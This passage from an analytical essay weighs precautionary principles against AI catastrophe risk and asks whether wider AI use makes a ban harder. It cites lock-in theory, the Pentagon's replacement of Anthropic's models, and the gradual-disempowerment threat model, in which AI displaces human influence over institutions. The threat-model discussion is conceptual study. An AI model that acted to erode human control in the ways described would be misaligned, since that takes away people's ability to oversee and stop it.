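Buying insurance meets these conditions well. AI may meet the condition about probabilities, since nobody can defend a figure such as 6 per cent with much confidence. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal about how AI might improve medicine.

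Counting later choices also means that a pause guarantees no minimum if development may resume afterwards. Its worst outcome is then the same catastrophe as that of developing now, so maximin ranks the two equally, even if the pause makes catastrophe half as likely. Only a ban that is certain to hold would have a better worst outcome, and no government can promise one. Gardiner's rule therefore gives very little guidance about AI when the risk is indirect.

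Steel objects instead that the rule gives no guidance about the difficult trade-offs that critics of precaution have in mind. In his version of the conditions, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up very little. Those critics would recommend the precaution in such a case, and so would many rules that usually conflict with maximin.

Steel's own proposal keeps the difficult cases and tests whether the precaution is proportional to the threat, as he thinks it should be. He breaks proportionality down into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

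In the earlier section on indirect risk, a treaty that left a 10 per cent chance of further development had a total risk of 0.6 per cent. That treaty passes the consistency test if the limit on total risk is 1 per cent. But if a jump in capability raised the later risk from 6 to 15 per cent, the total would be 1.5 per cent and the treaty would fail. To pass, it would have to reduce the chance of further development to below one in fifteen. The test therefore requires advocates of a treaty to judge its indirect risk by the standard they apply to development.

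Steel's efficiency test is relevant to the medical benefits that the full treaty would sacrifice. Suppose a narrower treaty restricts only the most powerful general systems and lets hospitals keep using AI. It might leave a 15 per cent chance of further dangerous development, because medical use would sustain the industry and keep its experts employed. Multiplying this by a later risk of 6 per cent gives a total risk of 0.9 per cent. That is higher than the full treaty's 0.6 per cent but still within the limit, so the test favours the narrower treaty if its overall drawbacks are smaller.

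If no measure passes, Steel allows officials to adjust the likelihood, the severity and the precaution to the case. They should also avoid any version of the principle that lets scientific uncertainty prevent action. This makes paralysis avoidable but gives officials considerable freedom. A government that wants a ban and one that wants rapid development could each look for a version that supports its policy. Requiring consistency would rule out some of these attempts, though probably not all.

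### Peterson's two theorems

Sunstein's objection depends on facts about risk, whereas Peterson's, in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), is logical. Peterson proves two theorems and concludes that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Stewart has since proved both theorems from weaker assumptions.

One theorem concerns a strict version of the principle, which requires people to prefer the act that is less likely to be fatal and to regard two acts as equally good if they are equally likely to be fatal. Imagine two research programmes that each carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first has a 90 per cent chance of curing a disease and a 9 per cent chance of achieving nothing. The second has a 9 per cent chance of curing the disease and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Under the strict principle, the programmes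 are equally good. But a sensible person prefers the first, because it is better for a bad outcome to be less likely, other things being equal.

A defender can avoid this objection by dropping the claim about ties. If two programmes are equally dangerous, the principle can allow the choice to depend on their other merits, and Stewart acknowledges that some defenders would want this. Indirect risk may change which programmes are equally dangerous, but it doesn't change how to choose between programmes that are.

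The other theorem concerns a more moderate version, which forbids an act only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to be fatal. Peterson argues that this version conflicts with the idea that a better chance of ordinary benefits can exactly compensate for some increase in the chance of a fatal outcome. Steel objects to the word "exactly" because officials who can only sort their evidence into classes such as "some" and "strong" cannot find the point of balance. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, also maintains that Peterson's argument fails. According to Stewart, one of Boyer-Kassem's main objections is that the theorem assumes people can compare fatal and ordinary outcomes on a common scale.

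Stewart's version requires only one pair of options in which the sufficiently more dangerous one is still acceptable. It does not need an exact balance or a common scale. For example, someone might accept a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 1 per cent to end all infectious disease. If a difference of 2 percentage points is enough to trigger the principle, that person cannot consistently hold it.

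The weaker assumption makes the theorem harder to escape but also less surprising. Under the principle, no benefit can justify a large enough increase in danger, which plainly conflicts with the assumption that a benefit does so in at least one case. The theorem doesn't show which of the two to give up, and a defender of precaution may refuse the 3 per cent.

### Stefánsson's results about small steps

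*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) derives a less obvious conflict. The argument requires a defender of precaution to accept only some small increases in danger for the sake of benefits, not any single large one. As evidence that people make such trades, Stefánsson observes that most endorse AI research despite warnings of catastrophe, because it promises safer roads and more accurate diagnoses. But people may accept these trades because they consider one system at a time.

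Suppose that a difference of 1 percentage point is enough to set off the principle, and that a government can choose among four programmes.

| Programme | Chance of catastrophe | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | Modest |
| B | 0.6% | Enough to make B better than A |
| C | 1.0% | Enough to make C better than B |
| D | 1.4% | Enough to make D better than C |

Each programme is only 0.4 points more dangerous than the one before, so the principle ranks the two by their benefits. B is then better than A, C than B, and D than C. If "better than" is transitive, D is also better than A. But D is 1.2 points more dangerous than A, so the principle requires the government to prefer A.

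This result applies to a rule about added risk that allows any option to serve as the baseline. Such a rule cannot paralyse a government that compares options by their overall danger, but it can rank the options in a circle. Measuring every option against one fixed baseline prevents this. If that baseline is A, the rule excludes D and permits B and C, and the government chooses between those two by their benefits. A fixed baseline also avoids counting the same future harm twice, which is why an earlier section proposed one.

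With a fixed baseline, a limit on added risk works like a limit on total risk. In a separate result, Stefánsson shows that limits on total risk are compatible with transitivity but can conflict with a principle he calls Sub-alternative Dominance. According to this principle, if every part of one plan is at least as good as the matching part of another, the first plan should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston all year.

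Suppose a regulator limits the risk of catastrophe to 1 per cent and receives applications for five useful farm chemicals, each with an independent 0.3 per cent chance of causing one. Under this rule, the regulator should approve each chemical considered alone but reject the five together, because their combined risk is about 1.5 per cent. To apply the limit safely, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit for approval, which is impossible. Vredenburgh's problem of scope has the same structure, with AI systems in place of chemicals.

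The dominance principle applies only if the parts do not affect one another, which matters for indirect risk. A person can sensibly enjoy a few drinks on any given evening and still object to drinking every evening, because the harm of each evening depends on the others. The snowball effect is a similar interaction, since a hospital's use of AI may make a bank's use more likely, and both may make it harder for society to stop. When parts interact, it is rational to approve of each alone and reject the whole.

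Indirect risk therefore weakens the charge of irrationality but adds to the practical burden, because officials judging the hospital's system have to predict what the bank will do. Where the risks are independent, as in the example of 0.2 per cent a year, Stefánsson's objection still applies in full.

### Putting catastrophe above everything else

Some defenders respond by refusing to trade catastrophe against ordinary benefits at all. The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed a lexical utility model in 2021. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters are the same. Steel and Bartha developed the model further in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023).

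The simplest model gives each outcome two values. One, *u*₁, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. The other, *u*₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The expected value of *u*₁ is then

**EU₁ = −(chance of catastrophe).**

The decision-maker picks the option with the highest EU₁ and uses the expected value of *u*₂ only to break ties. A programme with a 0.9 per cent chance of catastrophe and a benefit of 1 therefore beats one with a 1 per cent chance and a benefit of 1,000.

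The model overcomes several objections. It ranks any two options, so it avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes. Unlike Peterson's strict principle, it uses ordinary benefits to break ties. If both a ban and development could end in catastrophe, it favours the option less likely to do so. Steel and Bartha extend it to decisions that involve several catastrophic risks.

The drawback is that tiny differences in danger override everything else, and indirect risk makes such differences common. Suppose one clinic's purchase of a diagnostic system raises the chance of further AI development by a thousandth of a percentage point. If that development would carry a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe, the purchase adds 6 in 10 million to the chance of catastrophe. Unless something offsets this increase, the model forbids the purchase, however many patients the system would save. Almost anything people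 do with AI could have an effect of this size, and nobody could measure it.

The usual remedy is to ignore very small risks, which brings the model close to a precautionary principle with a trigger. Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024), argues that setting a threshold for which risks to ignore leads to one of three bad results: extreme weight on tiny differences, choice cycles or paralysis.

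A principle that draws an exact line between catastrophes and lesser harms has to give extreme weight to crossing that line. Stefánsson illustrates this with a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 patients in intensive care would count as a catastrophe and 9,999 would not. The experts expect at most 9,999 without a lockdown, and the government decides that the economic gain from staying open justifies the risk. Then an unreliable adviser predicts 10,000. If the government gives this prediction any weight, no economic gain can justify staying open, even though the prediction is only one patient above the experts' maximum.

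Stefánsson finds the same problem in the line for probability. He grants, for the sake of argument, that human extinction avoids it in the line for harm, since the difference between extinction and survival is not a matter of one more patient. Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. Stefánsson thinks the physicists were right to go ahead but could not be completely certain that the collider was safe. If they could ignore only risks below an exact probability, one more dissenting professor might have pushed their estimate just above it, and they would have had to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits.

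A vague line avoids such sudden changes but can produce cyclic preferences. Under the earlier vague limit, a risk of 0.5 per cent is clearly acceptable and a risk of 2 per cent clearly is not. Suppose that a government can choose among sixteen programmes whose risks rise from 0.5 to 2 per cent in steps of 0.1 percentage points. No single step seems large enough to turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one, so the government prefers each programme to the one before it because of its greater benefits. Yet it also prefers the safest programme to the most dangerous. The self-torturer's preferences form the same kind of cycle.

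The government could admit that somewhere in the middle it is unclear which of two neighbouring programmes to choose. If it may choose either, it can still reach 2 per cent. If it may choose neither, and has no other options, it is paralysed. Stefánsson also considers the answer that it is unclear what the government may do, but this only postpones the decision.

A point of no return makes the cycle more damaging. If a government can reverse its choices, it may move up to 2 per cent, return to 0.5 per cent and begin again. This wastes money, but the government can still get out of the cycle. If its citizens have come to depend on AI, it cannot return after moving up, and must keep a programme that it ranks below the one it started from.

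The trilemma also applies to a rule that counts only added risk, because that rule has a trigger too. Giving extreme weight to tiny differences seems the easiest of the three results to accept. Governments set exact speed limits and voting ages without believing that anything important changes at the line. Stefánsson mainly objects to the idea that the line marks a huge difference in value. He allows that the lexical model may serve real decision-makers better than its rivals, especially when time and information are short.

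An exact trigger is harder to apply once it includes indirect risk. In the earlier worked example, the limit was a rise of about 13.3 percentage points in the chance of continued development. The principle therefore permits a year of development that raises this chance by 13.2 points and forbids one that raises it by 13.4, whatever the benefits. But no forecast of what a society will do is accurate to a fifth of a percentage point.

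## Does wider use of AI make it harder to stop?

The snowball argument doesn't require an exact forecast of a society's later choices, but the forecast must have the right direction. Cappelen and colleagues think it plausible that each year of AI development makes stopping harder, but they offer no data to support this. Economists and historians have studied the same question about earlier inventions, and since 2025 companies and governments have tried several times to withdraw AI systems that people were already using.

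AI's popularity is not enough to confirm the claim. If people simply find AI useful, they may be just as likely to continue after a pause as after another year of development. There is a snowball effect only if what people do with AI this year makes it harder to stop next year.

### How a technology becomes hard to give up

David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have arranged so much around it that change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". He advised choosing technologies that people can still correct once the harm appears, and he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

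The economist Brian Arthur showed how a society can get stuck without anyone intending it. In the model of *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. For someone who prefers A, the two are worth

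**A: *a* + *r* × (number who use A)**

**B: *b* + *r* × (number who use B),**

where *a* is larger than *b* and *r* is the gain from each earlier adopter. This person nevertheless chooses B once B's lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. With *a* at 10, *b* at 8 and *r* at 0.1, that happens when B is more than 20 adopters ahead. If people who prefer B happen to arrive early and build up such a lead, everyone afterwards chooses B. A government that wants to win back someone who prefers A has to pay them 1 when the lead is 30, and 8 when it is 100.

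If B stands for working with AI and A for working without it, the model gives the snowball argument a mechanism, because each new adopter makes it harder to go back. This mechanism depends on *r*. When *r* is zero, nobody's choice affects anyone else's, so even a billion users create no lock-in. Using AI to translate a private letter is probably close to that case, unlike using it to negotiate with other companies' AI.

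Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that harmful lock-in is common. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which supposedly survived the faster Dvorak layout only because typists had already learned it. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they found that Dvorak's reputation rested largely on a badly documented wartime test by the US Navy, and that a more careful test in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining typists. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) argues that people often keep an old technology reasonably, because the benefits of switching wouldn't justify the effort and expense. Lock-in is harmful when people knew of a better arrangement and could feasibly have adopted it, but didn't. Liebowitz and Margolis think such cases are rare, because the owner of a better product can profit by helping customers switch.

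This is a good reply about keyboards, but it is weaker for AI because nobody owns the absence of AI or can charge for a catastrophe that did not happen. The snowball argument can also hold even if nobody made a mistake. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a technology's survival is poor evidence of lock-in, since it may have survived on its merits.

Politics can also end a lock-in. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory hastened the adoption of a single standard. Jedlička uses the case to show how one event can fix a technology's course for generations. But railways that used other gauges had to switch even though they had already laid track and bought trains for them.

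### From sunk investment to competition

Investment makes a technology harder to stop because nobody can get the money back. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and 20 a year to run, lasts ten years and earns 28 a year. It earns 280 in total and costs 300, so an investor who foresaw this would not build it. Once it exists, though, it earns 8 a year more than it costs to run, so the owner will resist closing it. The effect is strong but lasts only until the equipment wears out, when the owner has to decide again whether to spend 100.

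Human skills can decay when people stop using them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations carried out without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 patients, but the researchers compared existing records instead of assigning doctors at random, so differences between the two groups of patients might explain part of the fall. They also didn't test whether the doctors recovered their skill with practice. If a few weeks of practice are enough, a hospital could stop using AI fairly easily. Stopping would be much harder once the doctors who learned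 to work without AI had retired.

Organizations also build other systems around AI. *Scientific American*'s "How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?" explains that replacing one AI model with another on a classified network can take minutes, while removing each connection to other software takes much longer. Staff who have learned where the old model tends to go wrong also have to learn the new one's different mistakes. This work falls mostly on the people who have used AI most.

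As the AI industry grows, Jedlička expects AI companies, their employees and suppliers, and others who live off the industry to form a bloc that defends it. Jedlička also expects an opposing bloc of people who have lost jobs or independence to AI. Because these blocs would have opposite effects on the likelihood of a ban, the existence of interest groups alone does not show whether wider use makes AI harder to stop.

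Competition is the reason people most often give for carrying on. Cappelen and colleagues point out that countries without a ban could expect much faster economic growth, which would tempt others to abandon an international agreement. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) describes the extreme case in a thought experiment. In it, companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster, so a market with few rules favours companies that hand over work, and eventually management, to machines, whatever their owners want.

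However, competition would create much the same pressure to develop AI after a pause. It is therefore a good reason to think that development will continue, but a much weaker reason to think that this year's development makes later development more likely. A country that paused alone might even fall behind and become more eager to resume.

### Keeping AI without building stronger AI

Most of these mechanisms explain why people would refuse to give up the AI they already have, but a ban on developing more powerful AI would not require them to. A hospital that can't manage without its diagnostic system could keep it and still accept a law against building more powerful ones. Cappelen and colleagues overlook this difference when they argue that existing uses become harder to roll back and infer that a ban may become harder to impose.

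Use of today's AI and development of stronger AI are connected, because sales of today's systems pay for research into tomorrow's, and companies that rely on AI may oppose any law that could later reach them. An army that uses AI will also worry about enemies with better AI. But use can become much harder to stop while development becomes only slightly harder to stop. Suppose another year of development raises the chance that society will still be using today's systems in ten years from 80 to 99 per cent, but raises the chance that it will develop stronger ones only from 70 to 75 per cent. With a later risk of 6 per cent and a direct risk of 0.2 per cent, the year adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, half of the 1 per cent trigger, even though society has become almost completely dependent on AI.

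The difference matters less if the danger comes from wide use itself, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario of many small disruptions. People would then have to give up some of what they depend on to reduce the danger.

### Technologies that people gave up

By the 1980s, manufacturers were using chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. Chemists had warned in 1974 that these gases might destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required them only to halve their use of CFCs, but they soon tightened it. Rich countries ended almost all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

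Leaded petrol lasted longer. Companies began selling it in 1923 because lead prevents a damaging kind of combustion in engines, and it became the normal fuel for cars almost everywhere. Doctors warned from the start that lead was poisonous. From 1975 American carmakers fitted most new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so those cars needed unleaded fuel. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

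| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | More powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users could have instead | Other coolants and propellants | Unleaded petrol | Existing AI, or narrower systems |
| Evidence of harm | Measured loss of ozone | Measured lead in people's blood | For catastrophe, mainly argument and forecasts |
| Who made it | A small number of chemical companies | A few makers of the lead additive | A few leading companies, and others that can build on published models |
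| Position of countries that carried on | Treaty members restricted trade with them | New cars increasingly needed unleaded fuel | They might gain an economic and military lead |

These withdrawals were possible largely because people could keep their refrigerators and cars. Industry was also no longer united in opposition. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them and was developing replacements, and carmakers had their own reason to want unleaded petrol. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change from CFCs. A ban on more powerful AI could meet the condition about substitutes if people were content with the systems they had. The condition in the last row would be harder to meet, because a country that kept using CFCs gained very little over its neighbours, while one that kept developing more powerful AI might gain much more.

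The two cases show that people can withdraw a technology after wide use. Wide use may still make withdrawal harder, and the history of leaded petrol supports this, since almost a century passed between the first sales and the last. The two cases are also selected successes. By contrast, the world has known about the danger of burning fossil fuels for decades and still burns them in enormous quantities.

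### How much people use AI now

AI is widely used, but many people use it only occasionally. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, including more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 per cent used it daily. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users.

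None of these figures measures dependence. A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe each Sunday counts as a weekly user but would hardly notice its absence. The share of businesses that use AI may not show how much harm a sudden stop would do, because a handful of banks or power companies can matter more than thousands of restaurants.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes a little closer to measuring dependence, because it asks companies about results. In the survey, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The other 63 per cent may have little money to lose by stopping, which is evidence against the idea that dependence is already deep and growing everywhere. But the results are self-reported, and profit is an imperfect measure of dependence. A company might earn nothing extra from email, because its competitors have it too, and still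 be unable to work without it. The share could also stay at 37 per cent while the companies within it came to rely on AI far more heavily.

A better test is to take AI away and see what people do.

### What happened when someone withdrew an AI system

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become attached to its manner and described its removal as the loss of a friend. Within about a day, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers, and the company soon did.

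The reversal in August was temporary, although it looked like a small point of no return because people had become attached to GPT-4o by using it, and their attachment led OpenAI to bring it back. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and that time the decision held. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, since people who didn't pay could not choose it. Even so, it suggests that a withdrawal that fails at first may succeed months later, once most users have moved to something else, which in both cases here was another AI model.

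The US government's break with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was a larger test. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's technology, as CBS News reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. The Pentagon got six months to phase out the technology, which PBS reported was already in military platforms.

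In March, Air Force Times (2026) published accounts from staff and contractors of the obstacles they faced. Some staff were delaying the change because they were still using Claude to automate their work. The chief information officer of one agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Palantir, whose Maven system provides the military with intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, had to rebuild parts of its software. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel.

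The change took about seven months. In September the Pentagon's head of research, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had an interest in describing the change as easy. But by early October the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). That was about a month after the deadline and well ahead of the contractor's estimate.

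The Pentagon gave up one supplier and moved to models from OpenAI and other companies. According to Michael, Maven's users preferred the new versions of ChatGPT. One official told Vincent that staff were ordered to run all work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The episode is therefore good evidence that a determined institution can replace an AI model within a year, but almost no evidence that it could do without AI. The exception is the staff who returned to Excel. They could still do the work, though more slowly, which suggests that their old skills had survived a year or two of using AI.

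In August a federal judge struck down the government-wide ban because the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The judge also observed that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. A month later an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's separate blacklisting of the company, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The government-wide ban therefore failed because of the retaliation, not because agencies depended on Claude.

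The same government caused a much faster withdrawal on 12 June, when it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company responded by disabling them for everyone. DW reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June, and FedScoop adds that the two sides had agreed on guardrails by then. A company can evidently switch off a model on its own computers almost at once, at least when customers have had little time to arrange their work around it.

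The contrast with the Pentagon's seven months fits Collingridge's account, in which change is quick early on and slow later. But these are only two cases, and they differ in more than the age of the systems. In June a company had to obey an order about its own product, while at the Pentagon thousands of users had to change their habits.

### Losing the influence to stop

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask whether people who were willing to stop would still be able to make their institutions do it. States and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, people lose much of their influence over these institutions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

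Jedlička summarizes how this might happen. AI replaces workers and later the people who make economic decisions. It also produces a growing share of culture and may manipulate its audience. Eventually, AI runs the government as an efficient bureaucracy that no longer depends on democratic participation. Each loss makes the others harder to resist. For example, people without wages have less money for political campaigns, and a government that taxes machines has less reason to fear a strike.

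The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike shows the kind of influence people could lose. The writers won limits on AI use because the studios still needed writers. If AI had been able to write the scripts, the studios could have waited for the writers to run out of money. A society might reach this kind of point of no return even while most citizens wanted to stop and would accept large sacrifices to do so.

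Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding into powerlessness, where each change reinforces the danger and hardly anything opposes it. Yet new technology has often provoked organized resistance, as when English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and when farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička also expects results to differ between countries, since the European Union's tradition of social protection may soften the effects of job losses.

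People will probably resist, but they have to do so while they still have influence. The objection therefore makes a smooth slide less likely, but people could still revolt too late and fail, especially if AI strengthens the security forces, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The Gallup figures suggest that employers still need people for most work. Citizens can also vote whether or not they have jobs, although a government that no longer needed them might be less careful to respect their votes.

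### Automation as the cause of a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred think rapid automation would produce resistance, and that this resistance could succeed. If AI replaces workers quickly, many will lose their jobs before they can train for others. Some will see no point in retraining because they expect AI to take the next job too. Their anger could give labour movements the strength to demand a ban on advanced AI research. Small businesses and others who rarely think about human extinction might join them for economic reasons.

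The argument depends on automation happening quickly. If it is gradual, displaced workers find new jobs, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people blame themselves for failing to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

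They admit that this is ethically dubious, but consider it more defensible than exploiting accidents, since society generally allows employers to replace workers with machines. They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could itself be dangerous. Skilled people without work might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who refuse international cooperation, and tension between countries could lead to war. In practice, workers are also unlikely to follow leaders who helped destroy their jobs, so one group would have to speed up automation while another organized the opposition. If the public found out, the plan might backfire.

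Another objection is that the backlash would come too late, because companies could build dangerous systems before employers used AI widely. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will pay for expensive research only while earlier products sell, so widespread automation should come first. This helps their argument but doesn't settle the timing, since investors can fund research for years in the hope of later profits.

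Cappelen and colleagues doubt that unrest leads to lasting bans. They know of no good example in which fear for jobs permanently stopped automation across a whole field, and the Luddites failed. The one partial success they cite is a 1949 New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. But the state has defended the law as protection against fire, so it may not have been meant to protect jobs. The Luddites are also an imperfect comparison, since few textile workers in 1811 could vote. A stronger objection is that unrest would have to break out in several countries at about the same time, because unemployed Americans, for example, have little influence on Chinese policy.

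Fast automation would also strengthen the obstacles to a ban, and Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether this outweighs the stronger desire for one.

### Which effect is larger

The answer can change whether the advice is to pause or to develop for another year. In the earlier example, a pause leaves a 70 per cent chance that development continues, which makes the total risk 4.2 per cent. The table shows the total risk of developing for another year, depending on how that year changes the chance that development continues.

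| Chance of continuing after development | Total risk | Compared with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (dependence is much stronger) | 5.6% | 1.4 points higher |
| 70% (the effects cancel out) | 4.4% | 0.2 points higher |
| 67% (backlash is slightly stronger) | 4.2% | About equal |
| 60% (backlash is clearly stronger) | 3.8% | 0.4 points lower |

Development becomes the safer choice once it lowers the chance of continuing by more than about 3.3 percentage points, which is enough to offset the direct risk of 0.2 per cent. But the last row assumes that fast automation leaves the later danger at 6 per cent. If mass unemployment raised that danger above about 6.7 per cent, for the reasons Sterri and Skjelbred give, development would no longer be the safer choice.

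Uncertainty about the direction also weakens the case for a ban this year. Suppose a regulator thinks development is equally likely to raise the chance of continuing by 20 points or to lower it by 10. On average it raises the chance by 5 points, so the year adds 0.5 points of risk, which is too little to reach the 1 per cent trigger. To forbid development that year, the regulator would have to be about 78 per cent sure that it raises the chance by 20 points. Cappelen and colleagues are confident about the direction when they answer Vredenburgh, but undecided when they answer Sterri and Skjelbred. The two replies are consistent only if ordinary development causes less backlash relative to the dependence it creates than rapid automation does. That may be true, but they don't argue for it.

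Public opinion doesn't clearly support either side. The Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 50 per cent of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 37 per cent in 2021 and 52 per cent in 2023. From 2023 to October 2025, ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users to more than 800 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). Americans' level of concern did not change noticeably over that period. Respondents also give up nothing by saying they are worried, though they might lose a great deal under a ban.

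Political demands for a ban have grown along with AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports. Congress has not passed it. The bill is some evidence that AI's progress produces opposition, but AI became both more powerful and more widely used in the years before it, so it is hard to tell which change people were reacting to. If they react to AI's power, a pause in development would remove part of the reason for a ban, as Sterri and Skjelbred's argument requires. But if they react to lost jobs, opposition could keep growing during a pause as employers made more use of existing systems.

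The shock to employment that Sterri and Skjelbred describe has not happened either. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A loss concentrated among people starting their careers is closer to the gradual displacement that Sterri and Skjelbred say tends to prevent workers from organizing.

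Researchers could measure both effects more directly, for example by paying people to stop using AI. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. Several weeks after the payments ended, members of that group were still using Facebook about a fifth less than others. The pause had weakened the habit, and the snowball argument depends on this kind of difference between pausing and continuing. Repeating the experiment with AI every year would show whether people had to be paid more each time to give it up for a month, and whether a month's absence made the next one easier. Hospitals and banks could run a similar test by working without AI for a day and recording what failed.

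Researchers could measure the backlash by surveying the same workers before and after their industry adopts AI, and comparing them with similar workers in industries that have not adopted it. They would need to ask about banning stronger AI separately from giving up existing systems, and to state the downsides of each. Experiments on individuals will probably underestimate how much a whole society depends on AI, because someone who gives it up for a month can still rely on a bank, a hospital and an employer that use it.

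## Should a decision-maker take its own later failures as given?

Suppose such experiments showed beyond doubt that society will find AI very hard to give up. A government could stop now because it expects not to stop later, or it could continue for a while and resolve to stop later despite the difficulty. The right response depends on whether decision-makers should treat their own future failures as facts they cannot change or as choices they can still make. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly using examples of individuals, such as an addict or a lazy professor.

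### Reasoning back from the last decision

Sophisticated choosers start with the last decision they will face and work back to the first. The earlier decision tree, with outcomes worth 10, 6 and 2, needed only one such step, but a longer series can produce a surprising result. For example, someone might own a bottle of wine that they can open in any of the next four weeks. It would give 4 units of pleasure in the first week, 6 in the second, 10 in the third and 16 in the fourth. This person is impatient and always counts later pleasures at half their value.

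In the third week, the owner would compare 10 now with 16 a week later, which counts as 8, and would open the bottle. An owner who foresees this in the second week can't count on getting the 16, so they would compare 6 now with 10 a week later, which counts as 5, and would open the bottle that week. In the first week, they foresee that too, and compare 4 now with 6 a week later, which counts as 3. So a sophisticated owner opens the bottle in the first week and gets 4.

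A naive owner expects to wait for the 16, which counts as 8 and beats both 4 and 6. In the third week, the naive owner gives in to impatience and takes 10. In *Doing It Now or Later*, the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin find more generally that people who foresee their own lack of self-control put off unpleasant tasks less but are more inclined to take an immediate reward too soon. A government can make the same mistake. If it expects a reckless successor to build a dangerous system next year, it may build one itself this year, when it can at least insist on some precautions.

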